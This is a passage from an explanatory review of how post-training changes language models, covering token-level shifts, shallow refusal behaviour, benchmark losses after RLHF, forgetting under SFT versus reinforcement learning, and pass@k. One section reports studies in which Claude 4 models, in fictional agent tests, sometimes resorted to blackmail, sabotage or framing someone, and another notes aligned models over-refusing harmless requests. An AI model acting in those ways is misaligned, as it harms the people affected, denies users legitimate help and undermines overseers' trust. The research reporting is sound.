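"Thank" is the only shifted token of the twelve, but it accounts for 6.2 of the base model's 11.8 nats of loss on the sentence. After that token, the base model largely predicts the rest, including the fact the user requested. Lin and colleagues examined a real answer about the Chihuahua, in which the breed's name and most of the details about its weight and length were also at unshifted positions.

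The tokens that shift most often are stylistic, such as greetings, thanks, transitions like "However", the start of a list, and the "Remember" that opens a closing reminder. Words used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry", also shift often. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from pretraining, and presented this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

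As an answer goes on, the KL divergence between the two models falls, and the base model gives increasing probability to the tokens the post-trained model chooses. The mixture over formats described earlier would produce this decline. Suppose a base model writes like a polite assistant 5% of the time, and "Thank you for asking!" is 200 times as likely in that format as in the others. After that opening, Bayes' rule gives the assistant format a probability of 10 / (10 + 0.95), or 91%. The base model then predicts the rest of the answer much as the post-trained model would, although it would rarely have started that way.

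However, ranks don't reflect changes in confidence. In the earlier calibration example, training raised the probability of the model's first choice from 60% to 92%, but that choice would still count as unshifted.

### Disagreement where the base model is unsure

A base model's uncertainty is a good predictor of where its post-trained version will favor a different token. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) applied the ranking method to Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B. On school mathematics problems, when Llama 2's most likely token had a probability below 10%, the chat version's most likely token was different more than 90% of the time. Positions where the top probability was below 50% made up 11% of the total but included over 80% of the shifted positions.

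Part of this follows from comparing only the models' first choices. If a base model's two best candidates have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, a change of about 0.18 nats in their log-odds is enough to reverse their order. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, reversing the order takes about 4.6 nats. So even if training changed every prediction by the same amount, the two models' first choices would differ mostly where the base model was unsure.

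Fei and colleagues also tested how much these positions matter. They let a large base model write, and whenever its most likely next token had a probability below a threshold of 30% or 40%, they inserted a word from a much smaller post-trained model. This affected about 10% of the tokens. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the base Llama 2 70B scored 33.8 alone and Llama 2 7B Chat scored 42.5. Together they scored 57.9, slightly more than Llama 2 70B Chat at 56.7. Some of the gain probably came from getting the base model to answer the question at all, since Gemma 2 27B scored 12.4 without help and 70.3 with it.

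### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compares SFT with reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics problems, both starting from Qwen2.5-32B. It measures how far two models' next-token distributions differ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of each distribution's KL divergence from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2 (about 0.69 nats). Unlike a rank, it also reflects changes in confidence.

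On competition problems, divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 98% of token positions after a reinforcement-learning recipe called SimpleRL, and at more than 83% after another called DAPO. SFT changed predictions at many more positions, throughout the answer. With every method, divergence tended to be highest near the start. DAPO has no KL penalty, so reinforcement learning can leave most predictions nearly unchanged without one. This fits the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that training on a model's own samples limits forgetting.

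The comparison is only indirect evidence about RLHF. RLHF and reinforcement learning with a checker both train on the model's own answers, but a reward model's score can depend on the tone of every sentence, while a checker's score usually depends only on the final result. The changed tokens also differed from those in chat models. They included function words, reasoning terms and parts of equations, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. At about 30% of high-divergence positions, both the base and trained models ranked the same token first, so a count of ranks would have missed the change.

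### How a few tokens can decide the answer

Two models can agree at nearly every token and still write very different answers. These comparisons use text that the post-trained model wrote, so the base model predicts each token from the post-trained model's earlier choices. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the post-trained model writes a fifty-token answer that begins with "No". If the base model would have begun with "Yes", but after "No" would continue in exactly the same way, then 98% of the positions are unshifted even though the models would give opposite answers on their own.

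Small disagreements also compound. If each position independently had a 77.7% chance of being unshifted, two models that always output their most likely token would produce the same first ten tokens only 8% of the time.

*Sparse but Critical* measures how much the changed tokens matter by swapping them. In one test, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two diverged strongly, up to a set number of times. The other test reversed the roles. The base model alone solved 8.2% of the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

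| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the trained model | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Base model with some of the trained model's tokens | above 25% | above 44% |
| Share of tokens swapped in | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Trained model with some of the base model's tokens | below 8.3% | below 8.5% |
| Share of tokens swapped in | 5.0% | 10.1% |

Most of the base model's substitutes were plausible, and many meant nearly the same thing to a reader, but they still led to worse solutions. Swapping only the first few divergent tokens had a measurable effect. The share of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much training has changed a model's behavior.

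RLHF also trains a model to stay close to the reference model on the answers it generates, because the KL penalty adds up the per-token divergences between the two models on those answers.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Models that learn to refuse harmful requests change most at the start of their answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a post-trained Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". The KL divergence between each model and its base model, measured along answers that complied with the requests, was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

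The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answer had to start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training could therefore achieve much of its effect by making the model begin a refusal. A safeguard that depends mainly on how an answer opens is less robust than one that works throughout.

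Later predictions still differ somewhat from the base model's, though. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 near the twentieth token. At 0.5 nats, the post-trained model gives its own tokens, on a geometric average, about 1.65 times the probability that the base model gives them.

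### Why the change stays near the start

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, explains the pattern from the training gradient. Let hₜ be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. Position t contributes

E[ Cov(hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) ]

to the gradient of expected harm, where the covariance is over the choice of token t. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and training has no reason to change that prediction.

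Later tokens in a response get a training signal only if the model sometimes changes course there. Suppose a model begins to refuse 30% of the time, begins to comply 70% of the time, and always finishes what it began. If compliance counts as a harm of 1 and refusal as 0, the variance of harm is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. All of it comes from the opening, so later tokens get no gradient. Now suppose the model stops complying partway through 20% of the answers in which it began to comply, and these answers count as harmless. The variance becomes 0.246, of which 0.134 comes from the opening and 0.112 from whether the model later stops complying.

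Ordinary training rarely includes answers that begin to help and then refuse. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write SFT examples don't naturally write such answers. A model in RLHF that always opens with a refusal hardly ever samples them.

Young's derivation applies to any reward given to a whole answer, so it doesn't imply that preference training in general affects only the opening. If labellers reward clear explanations, tokens throughout the answer affect the reward, and the gradient reaches them. Because all positions share the same weights, changing the opening can also change later predictions. Young shows that these side effects would be unrelated to harm. They could explain some of the divergence that remained at the twentieth token in Llama 3.1 8B.

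*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar concentration for SFT and DPO from the base model's confidence once an answer has begun. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token. In the Chihuahua example, this is 0.998 for "Thank" and 0.10 for "Chihuahua". The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models and found that the probabilities did rise sharply after the opening, but they count values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum size, so the model's confidence weakens later updates without eliminating them.

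Several researchers have proposed ways to extend the change to later positions. Young proposes penalising the model at every position where it has a low probability of turning towards a refusal. At the optimum, this adds μγ^(t−1) to the log-odds of turning towards a refusal at position t, where μ is the strength of the penalty and γ sets how quickly it fades over the answer. If the base model's probability is 1% and μ is 5, a γ of 1 raises the probability to 60% at every position, while a γ of 0.9 raises it to just 2% at the twentieth token. The proposal is purely theoretical, and Young warns that moving further from the base model may reduce fluency or knowledge somewhat.

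Bach and colleagues trained models to put less weight on tokens that the base model favours more than the post-trained model does. They first tried a similar penalty during generation, without changing any weights. Divergence from the base model then stayed between about 6 and 10 nats over the first twenty tokens, while eight of nine benchmark scores changed by less than two points. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the divergence to a decision token instead of extending it through the answer. The model first writes an assessment that leads to this token, and its divergence from the untrained version peaks nearby and then fades. These results suggest that the usual objectives and data cause divergence to concentrate at the start, and that post-training can change later predictions when developers design it to.

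### From one situation to another

A learned behaviour may also be limited to situations like those in training. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests in which an AI agent could pursue its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

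They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests:

| Added training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons well about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
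| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Claude faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated audit, where training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehaviour. The content of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

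Next-token training on documents changed behaviour too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, followed by generic chat examples. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in further runs the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different principles. So the effect of later training depends partly on what the model has already learned to predict.

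These results count against the strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because advice in a chat and actions by an agent have little format in common. They fit a looser version in which training selects among characters the model learned in pretraining, which is how Kutasov and colleagues explain the effect of the stories. Most of the experiments used SFT or document training, so they provide less evidence about preference training, although the researchers saw similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Selecting examples with Anthropic's preference model worked worse than using an AI judge that checked for the specific misbehaviour.

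Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less favourable account of Anthropic's experience, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues settled on their advice data after trying many alternatives, and found that plain demonstrations of good behaviour did little even on very similar dilemmas. They worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller models and a limited set of scenarios. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model, gave different answers depending on whether it was asked what it believed or what Claude believed.

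## Benchmark scores before and after: what is lost

Post-training can make a model worse at predicting web text without making it worse at reading, translating or arithmetic, so researchers also test those skills directly. RLHF lowered several of GPT-3's scores considerably. Preference training seems to lower scores much less in recent open models whose developers publish results after each stage. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers, but their results conflict on how well KL divergence predicts how much it forgets.

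### The alignment tax on GPT-3

When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, scores fell on four tests. SQuAD contains questions about a passage, some of which can't be answered from it. DROP requires counting or arithmetic using information from a passage. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of several endings best continues a short description. The fourth test is French-to-English translation. The scores below, from Ouyang and colleagues, are for the largest models, with solved examples in each prompt.

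| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (word overlap) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (word overlap) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The plain RLHF model scored about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 13 below it on translation. Reinforcement learning seems to have caused most of the loss on every test except HellaSwag, where the loss came from SFT. This division between the two stages is only approximate, because RLHF started from a different SFT model, trained for fewer passes and with some pretraining text mixed in. It also depends on model size. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, SFT lowered the SQuAD score by 12 points, and the RLHF model scored slightly higher than the SFT model.

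Some scores rose after RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 75%. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 61% to 71%.

Part of the loss may reflect how the models phrase their answers. DROP and SQuAD scores depend on the overlap between the model's words and the expected ones. If the expected answer is "25 to 44", the correct reply "People aged 25 to 44 came second" would score only about 60 out of 100. Without examples in the prompt, SFT cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8. With examples, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, so it could still do the task. But the RLHF model scored well below GPT-3 even with examples, which makes format a less convincing explanation for its losses. HellaSwag scores don't depend on phrasing, because they are based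 on the probabilities that the model gives to the possible endings. The loss on HellaSwag was only about three points.

### Why pretraining text worked better than a larger penalty

Adding next-token training on pretraining text to RLHF (PPO-ptx) reversed most of these losses. With examples in the prompt, it removed the whole loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation, and it raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score. HellaSwag unsurprisingly showed the clearest gain, since it is the test closest to next-token prediction. Without examples, scores recovered less fully. The DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with GPT-3's 27.5.

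Ouyang and colleagues also tried to reverse the drops in benchmark scores by raising β, the weight on the KL penalty. In these runs they used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, left out the pretraining term and used GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at a β of 2, 100 times the default, scores on SQuAD and DROP didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A weight of 20 or more on the pretraining term restored both scores.

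The likely reason is that the standard objective, as described earlier, covers only answers to the training prompts, over 96% of which were in English. An update that damages French translation can therefore leave the KL penalty almost unchanged, whatever β is, but it raises the next-token loss on any French in the pretraining text.

With four pretraining examples for every sampled answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so the team settled on eight, which doubled the training time compared with using none. Longer training reduced the benefit. When the team doubled the length of a run with the smallest model, the model's SQuAD and DROP scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Adding pretraining text also reversed a little of RLHF's improvement, lowering the TruthfulQA score from 75% to 69%.

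### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows almost no change in the average exam score after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. The largest fall was in AP Microeconomics, an American secondary-school exam, from 90.0% to 76.7%. The largest rise was in AP Chemistry, from 58.3% to 71.7%.

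Score changes on individual exams are hard to interpret because some exams are short. On the AMC 12, a mathematics competition with 25 questions, a rise from 20% to 32% means three more correct answers. The average is better evidence, and it indicates that RLHF left GPT-4's ability to choose correct answers largely intact, although RLHF damaged the model's calibration. The average is weaker evidence about translation or reading comprehension, where InstructGPT lost most. OpenAI also disclosed too little about the training to show whether pretraining text helped prevent a loss.

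### Scores after each stage of an open model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after every stage of post-training. The table covers the 32B Think model, which reasons at length before answering. Its developers first released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable tasks, and later continued the training to 2,300 steps.

| Test | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
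|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 77.6 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 77.1 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | – | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | – | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
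| AlpacaEval (chat, AI judge) | – | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The base and SFT scores are not directly comparable. Ettinger and colleagues tested the base model with a separate set of benchmarks and formats, and the base MMLU figure here is an average over four groups of subjects. The post-trained models could write up to 32,768 tokens before their answers were scored. The SFT data contained about 2.3 million examples, many with reasoning written by other models, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The 52-point rise on MATH therefore reflects a change of format, much longer reasoning and whatever the model learned from those examples. The base model had already seen instructions and reasoning traces late in pretraining.

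The difference between the SFT and DPO columns is better evidence about preference training, because the test procedure stayed the same. Scores fell on three of the 17 benchmarks Ettinger and colleagues report for this model, and one of those falls was 0.1 points. The other two were on tests of following precise instructions, including a 3.3-point fall on IFEval. The 7B model also lost about two points on each of these tests, and two on MATH. IFEval scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points when the team re-evaluated the same models, so noise is unlikely to explain falls at both sizes. A plausible explanation is that the preference pairs rewarded generally better answers more than exact compliance with a word limit or format. Reinforcement learning on checkable instructions then more than made up the loss.

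PopQA shows why a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost knowledge. The score rose by 3.9 points after DPO in both the 32B and 7B models, far more than it varies between repeated evaluations. DPO may have taught the models some facts, but it seems more likely to have changed how readily they stated facts they already knew. The test counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected one, so naming more candidates could also raise the score. Reinforcement learning then lowered the 32B model's score to below its SFT level.

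DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but the longer reinforcement-learning run removed the whole gain. Later training on checkable tasks can therefore erode the results of preference training, just as preference training can erode earlier skills.

The Swiss open models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then training on a charter of principles. Every stage raised the overall benchmark average, which went from 47.3% to 55.0% for the 8B model and from 52.2% to 61.2% for the 70B. On benchmarks held out from development, each model gained only about three points. The alignment stages also made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These refusals fail the user, but they don't mean that the models have lost the ability to answer.

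### Why on-policy training forgets less

Comparisons between stages don't explain why one kind of training causes more forgetting than another. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the same model on the same prompts with either SFT or reinforcement learning. They taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools in separate runs. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. After training, they tested skills the model already had on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a programming test.

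A method could appear to forget less because it had learned less. To rule this out, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and old skills. At equal skill on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old skills. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with sharp losses on other tasks. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

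Their explanation is that many policies can solve the new task equally well, and on-policy training tends to find one near the starting model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions between the correct ones, the probabilities become 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the new model's answers, is 0.92 nats. If an SFT dataset contained only the second correct answer, a model that learned to give it every time would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be 2.30 nats.

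Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the nearest fully correct policy. The proof requires a family of policies with a simple mathematical structure that neural networks don't generally have, so for language models it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

One experiment tested whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting, using a small network that could be trained to completion many times. The network first learned to label pictures of digits and clothes. It was then trained further on the digits alone, with any even digit accepted as the label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on the clothes. A curve based on KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R²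 = 0.96). The opposite divergence did almost as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. For language models, the fit with KL(π₀ ‖ π) was weaker, at 0.71.

In the most informative test, SFT used the correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions, and it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's performance on both tasks. These results suggest that the answers a model learns to give matter more than whether its training uses a reward.

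### A weaker link between KL and forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in tests on four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The loss is the average fall in score on tasks the model wasn't being trained on, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Training task | Gain, SFT | Loss elsewhere, SFT | Gain, reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement learning |
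|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

But KL(π₀ ‖ π) predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of only 0.52 with the loss across models, methods and tasks. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line, though the comparison with 0.71 is imperfect because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve. Pooling tasks may also weaken the correlation, since KL adds up over the tokens of an answer and some tasks require longer answers. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks. After SFT on general knowledge with its own answers, it had a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points.

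Pooling can't be the whole explanation. *Retaining by Doing* gives detailed figures for two small models on three tasks. In all six cases, reinforcement learning had the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But between SFT on another model's answers and SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, the version with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six cases. KL divergence thus separates reinforcement learning from SFT in these experiments, but it poorly predicts which of two SFT runs will cause more forgetting.

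The severe forgetting after SFT on a model's own answers is surprising because, in theory, the correct answers among a model's samples follow exactly the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues identify as the nearest fully correct one. A likely reason is that SFT used a small, fixed sample of at most five answers per prompt, so it can keep raising the probability of those answers after the model has learned the task. The reinforcement-learning algorithm draws new answers at each step, and a prompt contributes no reward signal once all its sampled answers are correct.

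When the model wrote new training answers only at the start of each pass through the prompts, SFT reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This takes much less compute than sampling new answers at every step.

On-policy training does not always reduce forgetting. In a simplified simulation with bell-shaped distributions, the reinforcement-learning objective preserved an old skill better than the SFT objective if the starting model already had a separate peak that could move towards the new task. With only one peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. It also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from anything the model already did.

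### What this implies for RLHF and DPO

RLHF trains on the model's own answers, so both studies give some reason to expect it to forget less than SFT on outside text. But both used right-or-wrong rewards. Many policies can earn a perfect score under such a reward, so training can settle on one close to the original model. A reward model gives nearly every answer a different score, so the strength of the KL penalty and the length of training matter more in RLHF. InstructGPT lost benchmark performance even though it was trained on its own answers, so such training isn't sufficient protection.

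The closest evidence on DPO with a fixed dataset comes from another experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, on the chemistry questions. To separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of training against wrong answers, they compared reinforcement learning with and without wrong answers, SFT, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on pairs but has no reference model. SimPO's correct and incorrect answers came from other models. Both versions of reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, while SFT and SimPO caused more. These results suggest that lowering the probability of rejected answers doesn't protect old skills, and that DPO on other models' answers carries a risk similar to SFT's.

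Neither study tested DPO itself, and DPO's reference model could affect the result. The small losses in Olmo 3 also show that the damage can be limited, at least when developers try several learning rates and choose among the results, as that team did. If the findings about SFT also hold for DPO, having the current model write new pairs between rounds should reduce forgetting further.

### The cost of safety training to reasoning

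Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at reasoning, which researchers call the safety tax. This is usually attributed to safe example answers that come from people or other models, whose reasoning differs from the model's own. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that training on fixed examples also contributes, even when the model wrote them itself, because supervised fine-tuning gives every token equal weight although a few early tokens matter most for refusal.

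Their method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher is a frozen copy that receives an extra instruction, to refuse if the request is harmful or to help if it is benign. The other copy, the student, writes an answer without that instruction. At each token of the answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The update is small where the two already agree, so most of the change comes from tokens where the instruction makes a difference. On harmful requests, these were mostly the first ten or so tokens.

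The method works only if the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues tried 30 instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. They then trained three models with three instructions whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a more effective instruction led to fewer harmful answers after training, without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

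Across five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this training gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than SFT on either a larger model's answers or the model's own. The largest gains were in small models, with 8.85 points for a 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1 and 5.49 for Qwen3 0.6B. The method is not preference training, since it uses neither a reward nor comparisons between answers. Still, the results support the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that training on a model's own answers preserves old skills better when the model keeps generating new answers during training.

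## Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities or brings out existing ones

In small open models, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. In some experiments, the trained model also finds solutions that the starting model did not find in a thousand attempts. Whether those solutions count as new capabilities depends partly on how many attempts the starting model gets.

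The clearest tests use tasks with checkable answers instead of preferences, because a program can mark thousands of attempts as right or wrong. Some of their findings apply to RLHF, which also raises the probability of the model's own high-scoring answers and cannot reward an answer the model never generates. But a reward model may score a well-written wrong answer above a correct one, so RLHF can make correct answers rarer even when it works as designed. RLHF runs are also often shorter, because longer training is more likely to exploit the reward model's errors. The findings apply less to DPO, whose training pairs may contain answers the model would almost never generate itself.

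### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure indicates which problems the model can solve at all. Training can move the two in opposite directions, as in this invented test with two problems:

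| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 20% | 80% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 1% | 0.01% |
| Pass@1 | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| Pass@256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

Accuracy has almost quadrupled, but the chance of solving B within 256 attempts has fallen from 92% to 3%.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the RLHF optimum never lowers the probability of any correct answer. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, therefore cannot fall for any k. With a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1, the optimum would raise a 1% success rate on a problem to 99.6%. Falls in pass@k must come from the ways real training departs from this ideal. For example, real training samples only a few answers per problem, and an update for one problem can affect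 others.

### Base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained directly from the base model. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some post-training. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

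They also followed one run in detail, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

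On new problems, the first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in accuracy and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. However, three of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms compared ended with pass@256 slightly above the base model's on new problems.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19. Its base model solved all of those and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. In contrast, they found that a model fine-tuned on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts allowed per problem.

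Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by applying SFT and reinforcement learning to the same base model with the same dataset. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with one attempt, and the SFT model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning model scored 55.1%, the base model 63.2%, and the SFT model 66.9%. Next-token training can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve where reinforcement learning narrows it, presumably because the worked solutions used in SFT contain information that the model's own attempts lack.

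### Longer training on other tasks

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier studies had trained too briefly and on too narrow a range of tasks, mainly mathematics, which the starting models were already good at. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. They reported that on some tasks the starting model failed in every sample, while the trained model always succeeded. The starting model had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it was not a base model.

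*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's companion report, describes training on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. The team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent checkpoint so that the KL penalty would not hold the model near its starting point. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from better formatting, since the starting model put its answers inside the wrong markers, which lowered its scores even on simple arithmetic.

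Wu and colleagues, a team that includes several of ProRL's developers, then gave the starting model up to 16,384 attempts per problem and adjusted the scoring to accept equivalent answer formats. These are some of their results for the first version of the ProRL model:

| Task | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Number of attempts | Starting model, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
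|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice problems | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The dice problems show that small samples can mislead. The starting model solved none of them in four attempts, 36% in 256 and all of them in 8,192. Even 8,192 failures with no success wouldn't prove that success is impossible, because the true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Boxnet is better evidence for ProRL's claim, because the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts.

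Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model had missed and failed on 175 that it had solved. Wu and colleagues emphasise this imbalance, but the starting model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 problems, which left far more room for losses than for gains. The trained model lost 6.8% of the problems the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had missed. These figures suggest considerable turnover in both directions more than a narrowing of what the model can solve.

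### Lucky guesses

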